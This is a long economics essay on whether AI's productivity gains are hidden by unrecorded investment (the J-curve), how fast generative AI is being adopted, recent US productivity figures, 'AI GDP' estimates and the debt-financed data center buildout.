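A company can be worth more than its recorded assets even if it has made no unrecorded investment. If it faces little competition, it can charge high prices, and investors will pay for those profits. Some of the most valuable American companies both dominate their markets and own a lot of software. Estimating unrecorded investment by comparing share prices with software would then count monopoly profits as the value of training and reorganization, and overstate the productive assets the American economy has built up.

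It is sometimes difficult to tell whether high profits are a return on investment or a result of reduced competition. A retailer that spent ten years building an efficient delivery system may earn high profits because nobody can copy it quickly, while a company that bought its main competitor may earn the same profits without having built anything.

Bubbles cause a similar error. Level 3, a fiber company whose shares later lost 95 percent of their value, would have appeared to own enormous hidden assets in early 2000. Bounfour and colleagues partly guard against this by allowing average valuations to differ from year to year and from firm to firm. This prevents a boom that raises all share prices equally from counting as hidden investment, but not a boom limited to companies in software-heavy industries. The method finds the most hidden investment between 2006 and 2020, when American technology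 shares rose a great deal.

Economists who don't use share prices also find a lot of unrecorded investment, which is the best reply to the concern that a bubble inflated estimates based on share prices. Corrado and colleagues added up spending on training, consultants and managers' time, and a bubble does not affect those totals directly. McGrattan and Prescott (2010), in *Unmeasured Investment and the Puzzling US Boom in the 1990s*, looked for other signs of unrecorded investment. They found that research spending grew by 30 percent relative to GDP between 1994 and 2000, workers moved into computing and management jobs, and corporate profits fell while output rose. Firms that invest heavily and record the investment as a cost would show this pattern, although profits can also fall because wages rise or competitors cut prices.

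Bontadini and colleagues also measure intangible investment from spending, and find that software contributed less to productivity growth in Europe than in the United States from 2010 to 2019. This is consistent with Bounfour and colleagues' finding that American software was unusual, but it concerns investment that statisticians can already measure.

The spending evidence shows that firms make unrecorded investments worth roughly a tenth of output. It gives weaker support to any particular J-curve estimate, because the size of the dip depends on how much unrecorded investment accompanies each dollar of software, and the evidence does not show that this is two or three dollars.

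### The slowdown after 2004

Labor productivity growth in the United States halved to about 1.5 percent a year after 2004, but some of that slowdown could be a measurement error if firms were reorganizing around smartphones, online platforms and early AI at the time.

A measurement error can explain a slowdown only if it gets worse when the slowdown starts. An error that lowers measured growth by half a point both before and after 2004 doesn't affect the size of the slowdown. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf applied this test in 2016, in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* They found that official prices for computer hardware had understated progress in both periods, but the effect on productivity was larger before 2004, when more of the hardware was made in America. Correcting the prices therefore made the slowdown in labor productivity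 larger.

Syverson reached a similar conclusion in 2017, in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*. He estimated that the slowdown had reduced annual American output by about $3 trillion, far more than the value people got from free online services. He also found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, by amounts unrelated to how much information technology each country made or used.

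These two papers mainly tested whether statisticians had missed better products and free services, rather than unrecorded investment by firms. But the J-curve estimates don't explain most of the slowdown either. An earlier version of the article by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put true total factor productivity 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 points a year, a fifth of the 1.5-point slowdown in labor productivity. Even a fifth overstates how much of the slowdown the correction explains, because the gap was also widening before 2004, so the correction raises growth in the earlier period as well.

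Corrado and colleagues' figures also suggest that missing output has a modest effect on growth over long periods. A rise in missing output from 5 percent to 12 percent over fifty years adds only 0.13 percentage points a year to output growth.

Bounfour and colleagues published larger estimates for the US in 2026, but they found little unrecorded investment in Europe and Japan, where productivity growth also fell. Unrecorded investment may have held down American productivity figures in the late 2010s, but something else must have caused the slowdown that rich countries shared.

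Syverson's 2017 paper is compatible with the J-curve, which he later developed with Brynjolfsson and Rock, because official statistics can understate the level of productivity by a lot, and its growth by a little, while the slowdown can still be real.

### What would count against a J-curve

The most serious problem with using the J-curve to forecast is that it can be used to explain away any weak figure. In the example of the firm, official output per worker is 0.90 during the redesign whether or not the redesign eventually works. Syverson writes that even if measured growth stayed slow while AI was in wide use, this would not show that AI lacks productivity effects. This is correct, but it means that someone who expects large gains from a technology can keep expecting them for a long time without being contradicted.

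Unrecorded investment can hide only a limited amount of growth, however. To hide one percentage point in a given year, it has to rise by about 1 percent of output. In an economy of about $30 trillion, firms would have to spend $300 billion more on training and reorganizing than they did the year before. To hide a point of growth every year for five years, they would have to raise their annual spending by $1.5 trillion over that period. They would need to spend more than this, because the earlier investment would start to raise recorded output in the meantime.

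Spending on that scale would be easy to see. Firms would move large numbers of employees from their usual work onto redesign projects, consultants' revenue would rise sharply, and workers would report many more hours of training in surveys. If productivity growth is weak and none of this is happening, the J-curve is probably not the reason.

The other test is whether official growth speeds up once a technology is in wide use and firms have stopped increasing what they spend on reorganizing. According to the model, official growth should then exceed true growth, so it should be visibly faster than before. If training and redesigned work lose 40 percent of their value a year, less than a tenth of what a firm built is left after five years. At 20 percent a year, about a third is left. So if official growth is still no faster five to ten years after the spending levels off, the investment probably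 did not produce much.

Economists can run a version of this test on individual firms without waiting for national figures. Firms that reorganize early should fall behind similar firms at first and then overtake them. If they never catch up, they have spent the money without building a productive asset.

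## How far has AI spread, and does it show in productivity yet?

Generative AI has reached users faster than personal computers or the internet did, but most workers still use it for only a small part of the working week. American productivity has grown faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s. The evidence that AI caused the faster growth is weak, partly because it began a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

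### Adoption lags

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 166 countries took to start using 15 technologies from the past two centuries. The average lag between a technology's invention and its first use in a country was 45 years, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This trend started long before computers, so digital technology cannot be the only reason for it.

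These lags end when a country starts to use a technology, even if few people use it at first. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between rich and poor countries had been narrowing in how soon they adopt new technologies, but widening in how much they use them.

AI seems to fit this pattern. People in much of the world could try ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI released it, so the lag, as Comin and Hobijn define it, was close to zero, but use still varies greatly between countries. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares each country's share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with its share of the working-age population. A country that uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population scores 1. Israel scored 7 and Singapore about 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The index covers only Claude, so it understates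 AI use in countries where people prefer other chatbots.

Long delays also happen within rich countries. The first industrial robot started work in 1961, and sixty years later only 12 percent of American manufacturing establishments used robots, according to the Economic Innovation Group. Even among makers of cars, aircraft and other transportation equipment, only 31 percent did.

### AI, personal computers and the internet at the same age

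Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, three economists who have surveyed Americans' use of generative AI since 2024, compared it with computers and the internet at a similar age. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* explains how they chose the starting points. They start personal computers with the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet with its opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and generative AI with ChatGPT in November 2022. The table combines these dates with the early results that Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) reported and the latest survey, from May 2026, in Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*

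| Technology | Starting point | Share of Americans using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | August 1981 | 20% after three years |
| Internet | April 1995 | 20% after two years |
| Generative AI | November 2022 | 39% after two years, 62% after three and a half |

Each starting point is debatable. Hobbyists were buying small computers in the 1970s, and universities were using the internet long before 1995. Counting from those earlier dates would make AI's lead larger. OpenAI began selling access to a language model in 2020, but counting from then would add only about two years to AI's age.

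Generative AI's lead over early PC and internet adoption comes mostly from use at home. At work, it is spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, so its pace there looks fairly ordinary. In VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*, the researchers attribute the faster spread at home to differences in portability and cost.

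### Why AI started ahead

In 2022, most Americans could try ChatGPT for free within minutes because they already had a phone or laptop and an internet connection. Earlier technologies were harder to get. A family that wanted a personal computer in 1981 had to spend several weeks' wages on one, and getting online in 1995 took a computer, a modem and a subscription. Appel and colleagues also point out that people can use AI by typing or speaking, without special training.

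Unlike the figures for AI, the figures for computers and the internet include years of waiting for people to buy equipment. Investment during earlier booms paid for much of the infrastructure that AI uses to reach people, including some of the fiber that telecommunications companies buried in the 1990s.

Existing devices do much less to speed up the later stages, when companies have to change how they work. Appel and colleagues studied businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software. They found that complex tasks depended on giving the model the right information about the company, and some firms may first have to reorganize their data at considerable cost. Factories faced a similar problem with electric motors.

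### Access, use, hours and redesigned work

Surveys of AI adoption measure several things that are easy to confuse. A worker may have access to AI without using it, use it once a month, use it for hours every day, or have a job that the employer has redesigned around it. Productivity depends mostly on heavy daily use and job redesign.

| What the survey measures | Latest American figure |
|---|---|
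| People aged 18–64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 62%, May 2026 |
| Workers who use it for work | 45%, May 2026 |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39.2%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 6.3%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of all work hours that people think it saved | 2.2%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Firms that use AI in a business function | 18%, November 2025 to January 2026 |

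Bick and colleagues survey about 5,000 people in each round. They show each worker the ten most important tasks in that person's occupation, then ask which ones the worker does and which of those AI regularly helps with. AI use is most common in tasks such as reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, where about 60 percent of the workers who do the task use it. Almost nobody uses it to drive trucks or collect samples from patients.

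Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 80 percent of occupations have adoption rates above 20 percent, but only about 15 percent have rates above 70 percent, and no task has a rate that high. Two people with the same job often differ in whether they use AI. People who learn to use AI for one task tend to start using it for others, so use may deepen without any change in the technology.

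Generative AI is spreading quickly among managers, who have some power to redesign work. The share using it for their jobs rose from 49.6 percent to 71.9 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. Surveys disagree about workers in general. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks three surveys of use at work, of which two show a continued rise toward 50 percent and one shows a fall. It also reports that nearly 90 percent of generative AI users use it weekly, but only about a quarter use it daily.

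Hours of use have grown more slowly than headlines about adoption suggest. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of workers who had used generative AI at work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours spent using it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers suggests that AI's share of a typical user's hours rose only from about 15 to 16 percent, so most of the extra hours came from new users. Bick and colleagues likewise find that weekly hours of use among people who use AI for work have been flat since late 2024.

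Hours of human use may become a worse measure as AI systems work for longer on their own. A programmer may get several hours of work from a coding agent after giving it instructions for ten minutes. Surveys can also miss AI built into other software, because workers may not realize they are using it.

### Why surveys of firms disagree

Estimates of how many American firms use AI range from 18 to 78 percent. The lower figure comes from a Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, which counts firms that use AI in a business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes that survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia at about the same time. It found that 78 percent of American firms used AI, compared with 69 percent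 across the four countries.

John Haltiwanger, one of Bonney's co-authors, explained in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that part of the difference arises because the executive survey gives more weight to firms with more employees, and large firms adopt AI earlier. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but 26.6 percent of employment, according to TechInformed. If every larger firm used AI and no small firm did, adoption would be 5 percent when counted by firm and 73 percent when weighted by employment.

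Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the Census figure rises only to 32 percent when weighted by employment, still less than half of 78 percent. The survey questions also differ. An executive may count a few employees writing emails with a chatbot as AI use, while a firm answering the Census question may not consider this part of a business function. Answering a separate Census question, 23 percent of firms reported AI use by workers, or 41 percent weighted by employment. Executives who join a voluntary survey panel may also run firms that are more interested in AI.

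Firms' use of AI is limited in both surveys, despite their different totals. Bonney and colleagues report that 65 percent of firms limit workers' use to three or fewer tasks, mostly writing, analyzing documents and searching for information. About two-thirds use AI to help people with tasks, and 2 percent report cutting jobs. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 89 percent say it has had no effect on sales per employee at their firms over the past three years.

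The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. American executives expect 2.25 percent, or about 0.75 points a year. That gain would be roughly as large as the increase in American productivity growth since mid-2022. The forecasts leave out companies that don't exist yet, which matters if new firms can organize around AI from the start, as many firms did with electricity when they built factories in the 1920s.

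Most of any future gain will have to come from firms that already use AI. In a later round of the survey, which covered seven countries between May and July 2026, only 4 percent of firms on balance expected to move from using no AI to using some over the next three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Firms in most countries expected their use of generative AI to fall. Some executives may regard their current projects as experiments, which could explain why they expect to use less of a technology that is improving so quickly.

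### What happened in Danish workplaces

Executives may not notice small changes in productivity, and workers may exaggerate them. To avoid relying only on their opinions, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey to Danish government records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation every month. The survey, conducted in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect early, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers.

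Access was not much of a barrier. Even where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided them, about 40 percent of workers had used one at work. But employers made a large difference to how much people used them:

| | No support from the employer | Encouragement, company chatbots and training |
|---|---|---|
| Had used a chatbot at work | About 40% | 93% |
| Used one daily | About 7% | 28% |

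In the workplaces with the most support, 19 percent of workers said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Employers that encourage AI may already have more enthusiastic workers, so encouragement probably didn't cause the whole difference.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings and hours had changed since ChatGPT's release for workers who used chatbots and for similar workers who didn't. The differences were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The differences were close to zero even for people who used chatbots every day or reported saving a lot of time. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also had about the same employment and wage bills as those that didn't.

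Jobs did change in ways that don't show up in earnings records. About 8 percent of chatbot users without employer support had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with about 17 percent of those with it. Among users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other work. The few who changed occupations tended to move into better-paid ones, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers.

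The study is better evidence about pay than about productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard had company financial data only up to 2022, so they could not test whether workplaces with chatbots produced more. A worker can produce more without being paid more, especially if everyone else in the office uses the same tool. The data on pay and hours end in December 2024, before AI systems could reliably carry out long tasks by themselves. They show that two years of chatbots had little effect on pay and hours, which fits the slow start of earlier technologies, but they are little evidence about the systems that firms were adopting in 2026.

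Other studies of firms find gains, at least after a while. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reviews research up to March 2026, including a study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. That study estimated that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent, and by more in firms that spent more on training. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, so the result largely concerns older kinds of AI, such as software that finds patterns in data.

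*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a Census Bureau working paper, comes closer to testing the J-curve on individual firms. It uses data for 2017 and 2021 on American manufacturers' use of industrial AI, and finds that productivity and profits fell in the short run before longer-term gains. Factories that install AI in their production lines probably face larger adjustment costs than offices that buy chatbots, so the dip may not be as large in offices.

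### American productivity since 2022

Labor productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 percent in the 2010s. This speedup is smaller than the one in 1995–2004. If the faster pace lasted a decade, income per person would be about 7 percent higher than at the 2010s pace, Syverson calculates in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group.

The pickup in productivity growth began too early for AI to explain all of it. After the pandemic, Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates, and both can raise productivity by moving workers to more productive firms. AI spending wasn't large enough to see in national investment figures until 2025, so it could be sustaining a pickup that something else started.

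Syverson tried to separate AI from these other causes by comparing sectors. He calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of hours worked. If a sector with 10 percent of hours raises its productivity growth from 1 to 3 percent a year, its contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. He then checked whether contributions rose more from 2007–19 to 2019–25 in sectors where more firms used AI.

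Productivity has accelerated more in industries that use more AI, but the correlation is so weak that chance could explain it. Retail weakens it most, because retail productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. But Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it is inconvenient, and dropping retail would be especially odd because shops and warehouses produced a large part of the gains from computers in the 1990s.

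Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. Information, finance and professional services use AI most, and they have also bought the most software for decades. The later period starts in 2019, so more than half of it passed before ChatGPT or soon after its release. Soto and colleagues avoid part of this problem by tracking sectors with high, medium and low exposure to AI over time. The most exposed sectors have faster productivity growth, but the trends in all three groups have stayed roughly the same. Soto and colleagues would take a widening gap between the groups as early evidence that AI was raising productivity.

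### Has the harvest begun?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson based his claim that the harvest had started on a revision to the employment figures. The government had first reported that the US added 584,000 jobs in 2025, then cut the number to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024 (Ma). Output had kept growing at a healthy pace, so each hour of work must have produced more, and he estimated productivity growth at 2.7 percent. He also said several more periods of sustained growth would be needed to confirm the trend.

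Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had doubted that AI was visible in the national figures, changed his mind in March 2026. According to Imas, Furman calculated from the revised data that productivity grew 2.8 percent over the previous year and 2.5 percent a year over two years. To remove the effect of recessions and recoveries, he also measured growth between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, two high points of the business cycle. It averaged 2.2 percent a year, the second-best result for any cycle since 1973 but only average for the period since the Second World War.

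Later figures have been weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that productivity had grown 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the past two years. That is above the rate of the 2010s and almost equal to the average since mid-2022. But if AI had begun to add more to growth in 2025, one would expect the rate to hold steady or rise as more people used AI, and it fell.

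A fall over a few quarters doesn't refute Brynjolfsson's view either, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year and later revisions can be large, as they were for the mid-1990s. On current figures, growth has been faster than in the 2010s for four years but hasn't clearly sped up since AI became common.

Workers' estimates of time saved offer a rough check on how much AI could have contributed to productivity. By the second quarter of 2026, workers thought generative AI was saving 2.2 percent of all work hours, up from 1.6 percent in late 2024 (FRED Blog). If they turned all the saved time into extra output, productivity would have risen by about 0.6 percent over that period, or roughly a third of a percentage point a year. That could account for about half of the 0.7-point pickup in productivity growth since mid-2022.

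*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 executives, whose answers suggest an effect of the same order of magnitude. According to Imas's summary, their answers implied that AI raised labor productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected these gains to roughly double in 2026, but they perceived substantially larger productivity gains than their firms' revenue implied. At the low end, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would add only about 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity growth in 2025.

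Estimates based on people's impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. They believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. The experiment was small and the tools are now out of date, so the slowdown probably no longer holds. The programmers' misjudgment is still a reason for caution about any survey of time saved, including recent ones.

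A worker who saves time may spend it on a longer break or on work of little value. Soto and colleagues give another reason why gains on single tasks may not show up in national statistics. If a programmer writes code 10 percent faster but still waits for someone to review it, the company may not release its software any sooner. But national productivity could rise more than workers' answers imply, because the people who use AI most tend to have highly paid jobs, so an hour they save is worth more than average.

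Taken together, the estimates make it plausible that AI added a few tenths of a percentage point to annual productivity growth by 2025. An effect that small is hard to tell apart from ordinary variation in the national data, and it would be far below the gains some AI enthusiasts talk about.

### Are falling prices hiding AI's output?

Some economists think AI looks small in the statistics partly because its price is falling sharply. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a brief for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) propose a separate measure called "AI GDP". They treat AI as an island that sells its services to the human economy and imports electricity and workers from it. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it imports.

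Their longer paper, *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), estimates how much computing American data centers do from the electricity they use, and values it at the price of renting chips. Spending on AI computing rose from about $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of the computing trains models and supports research, and that the other half answers users' requests. Adding the profits on AI services gives their total for 2025:

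| Part of AI GDP | Billions of dollars, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Workers who build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| Data center workers | −0.4 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

This is close to the annual revenue of American passenger airlines, and it grew about 145 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. The growth figure in the brief, about 2,600 percent a year, is higher because it is adjusted for prices.

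To make that adjustment, Korinek and McKelvey followed the cheapest available model at each level of performance on standard tests. The price of a given amount of text from such a model fell about 97 percent a year. Answers also grew longer, by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so the effective price fell about 94 percent, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much each year. Spending on answers rose about 2.4-fold a year, so the output of answers grew almost 39-fold (2.4 × 16). Computing for training grew more slowly once adjusted for quality, which lowers the overall figure.

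GDP shows little of this, for two main reasons. First, when a company buys AI, statisticians treat it as an ingredient in whatever the company sells, like a baker's flour, so they do not count it separately. Second, the price of a given AI ability has fallen almost as fast as output has risen, so revenue has grown much less than use. Revenue-based measures also leave out the millions of people who use chatbots for free.

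### Weaknesses of the "AI GDP" argument

Whether GDP misses gains from AI depends on how buyers use the extra output. Suppose a law firm spends $10,000 on AI this year and the same amount next year, when it gets 16 times as many answers. If the firm uses them to handle more cases, its revenue rises and GDP already includes the gain. If it gives clients better advice for the same fee, GDP may miss the improvement. If it uses them to write longer memos that nobody needs, there is no gain to measure.

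The price index also assumes that a model's test score measures its value to users. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that this link is uncertain and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. As answers get cheaper, people tend to ask less important questions. Valuing all of 2025's output at 2023 prices gives a real AI GDP of about $31 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. Customers would have bought only a tiny fraction of those answers at the old prices, so this figure doesn't measure what AI was worth to them.

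Several other inputs are rough guesses, including how AI companies divide their computing between training and answering requests, which nobody outside the companies knows. Korinek and McKelvey also assume that the rental price of each type of chip stayed constant, that AI companies sell answers for 1.5 times what the computing costs, and that their profit margins did not change much. Most of these assumptions affect the $250 billion figure more than the growth rate, which would still be very high if they were different.

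A reader of the newsletter Import AI objected that GDP already adds up consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and asked what value AI creates outside them. This is a good objection to treating AI GDP as output that statisticians forgot to count. It is less convincing about real growth, which is measured by adjusting spending for changes in price and quality. These adjustments are often too small for technologies that improve quickly.

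Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvements in AI had passed directly into final goods and services, real GDP would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025, which they present as an upper bound. They also accept earlier findings by Byrne and colleagues and by Syverson that errors in measuring technology were too small to explain the productivity slowdown after 2004, and they do not claim that errors in measuring AI are large enough today to change the headline figures much. Their argument therefore gives little support to the idea that a large productivity boom is already happening but missing from the statistics.

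Their stronger claim is that rapid growth in AI's output could turn into rapid GDP growth if AI can replace workers across much of the economy. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so the gains could only be as large as the human activities they improved. Replacing workers would weaken this limit. Korinek, who also works at the Anthropic Institute but wrote the paper in his academic role, thinks such growth could catch central banks and finance ministries unprepared.

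In that case, companies would compare the price of AI with the wages of the people it replaces instead of the price of last year's model, and would be willing to pay much more for it. AI's price would fall more slowly or even rise while use kept growing, so its revenue would grow much faster. Korinek and McKelvey see possible early signs of this in the rising price of computing and businesses' rapid adoption of AI coding tools.

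## Is AI earning enough to pay for its infrastructure?

The AI data centers already in service seem to earn more each year than they cost. Companies are building so many more that, by one estimate, revenue would have to grow 64 percent a year to cover the cost. Revenue has grown much faster than that over the past year, although OpenAI's stalled in the autumn of 2026. AI investors also have less time to earn back their money than investors in earlier booms did, because most of it buys chips that may be useful for only about five years.

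### Investment as a share of the economy

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in American AI data centers from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. The table compares that share with the averages for earlier American booms, taken from Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft. The last column is each average multiplied by the number of years it covers.

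| Boom | Years | Average share of GDP a year | Total, as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% | 62% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 23% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | 29% |
| Telecoms and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 6% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% | 29% |

Van Nieuwerburgh also ranks AI above the American canal boom, though any percentage for canals is rough because economic historians have had to reconstruct GDP for the 1820s and 1830s. In an average year, AI would take up 50% more of the economy than railroads did. Over the whole period, it would take up about half as much as railroads, because the railroad boom lasted three times as long.

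Published figures for American railroads range from about 2 to 6 percent of GDP, mainly because some are averages and others are peaks. The 2.4 percent in the table is an average that includes the depression after 1873. Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, gives about 2.5 percent for the 1870s and 1880s. The 6 percent figure is for 1870 alone and comes from the investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*

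A claim that railroad spending peaked at about 20 percent of GDP also circulates online. A forum user, tripletao, looked for its source and found only a William & Mary working paper with much lower figures. They run from 2.5 percent in the 1830s to 2.9 percent in the 1850s, with 4.3 percent for 1848–54. The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the 4.3 percent figure also includes the effects of earlier construction.

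Comparing one boom's average with another's peak can reverse their ranking. An article from Columbia Business School described Van Nieuwerburgh's earlier AI estimate, an average of 2.8 percent, as larger than the railroad boom at its peak. That estimate was larger than the railroads' average but less than half of Tunguz's figure for 1870. The telecoms figures also differ, with a peak of 1.2 percent from Tunguz and an average of 0.8 percent from Van Nieuwerburgh.

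Spending totals also depend on what they include. Epoch AI, a research group, counts data center construction, networking equipment and only the part of computer spending above the earlier trend. Others count everything the largest technology companies spend on buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses.

### Why the AI estimate went up

Van Nieuwerburgh measures data centers by the power they can draw. A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). The total includes $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for the power supply.

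In March he multiplied this cost by 200 gigawatts of planned capacity and got $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP a year. In September he used the same cost per gigawatt but expected companies to finish only 183 gigawatts by 2032, which would cost about $7.5 trillion. He also counted the money they would spend by then on another 118 gigawatts due to open later, which appears to account for the other $2.8 trillion in his higher estimate.

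Both figures are projections, and much of this capacity is only planned. In March the United States had about 50 gigawatts of data centers and another 36 gigawatts under construction. British companies canceled a third of the lines authorized in the Railway Mania. If companies cancel the same share of the projected AI investment, the remaining investment will average 2.4 percent of GDP a year, the same as for the American railroads.

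Forecasts of data center spending have varied widely within a single year. In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, reported forecasts that American data center spending would be 0.8 to 1.3 percent of GDP in about five years (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). Van Nieuwerburgh's September projection is almost three times the top of that range.

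### Spending so far

The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026. That would be about 2.5 percent of American GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad and some on things other than AI.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that data centers and computer equipment factories made up about 1 percent of American GDP in mid-2025. They found that the AI boom was then about as large as the American shale oil boom of the 2010s and half as large as the rise in computer spending in the 1990s. Australia's mining boom and Japan's commercial property boom were each more than five times as large relative to GDP. AI spending has roughly doubled since mid-2025. A chart from the investment company Vanguard shows AI investment rising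 by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP by the boom's fourth year, faster than Vanguard had forecast in December 2025.

The boom is also concentrated in the United States. The economics newsletter Apricitas reports that when American companies were announcing their 2026 budgets, investment in computers in Canada and Britain was still below its 2022 peak, and spending in Japan and the European Union had not sped up much. Chinese investment in software and information technology rose about 20 percent in a year, from a much lower level.

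Much of the American money spent on data centers goes abroad, however. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) points out that American companies design most AI chips but factories in Asia make most of them. Data center spending therefore adds less to American GDP than its size suggests, because GDP leaves out imports.

### From cash to debt

Until recently the largest technology companies paid for their data centers out of profits. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their combined capital expenditure in 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses generate) for the first time, so they would need other funding for the rest.

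One growing source of funding is private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies and usually hold the loans until repayment. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and from less than 1 percent to almost 8 percent of all private credit loans. They expected the total to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion that the hyperscalers need between 2025 and 2028.

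Technology companies also sell stakes in their data centers and then rent them. Meta did this with Hyperion, a $30 billion project of about 2 gigawatts, selling 80 percent of its ownership. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that a company's accounts can show little debt while the separate companies that own its buildings owe a great deal. He expects loans to cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost of buildings and power equipment, while technology companies mostly buy the chips themselves.

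Suppose a data center building costs $10 billion, and the owner borrows $7.5 billion to pay for it. If the tenant leaves and the building is then worth only $7 billion, the owner loses its entire $2.5 billion investment and the lenders lose $500 million. If the owner had borrowed only $2 billion, it would still have $5 billion and the lenders would lose nothing. AI companies began with relatively little debt, as British railways did, but are moving toward the heavy borrowing that bankrupted many American railroads after 1873.

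Private credit lenders charge AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate compared with 6.1. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating AI's future profits. Both groups could also be right, because lenders earn the same interest however well a company does, while shareholders keep the gains. A company that might either fail or become enormously profitable can therefore have both a high interest rate and a high share price.

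### What AI companies earn

The most reliable revenue figures are Anthropic's, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is privately held, so its figures come from people who have seen them. The table uses figures from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*.

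| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.8 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
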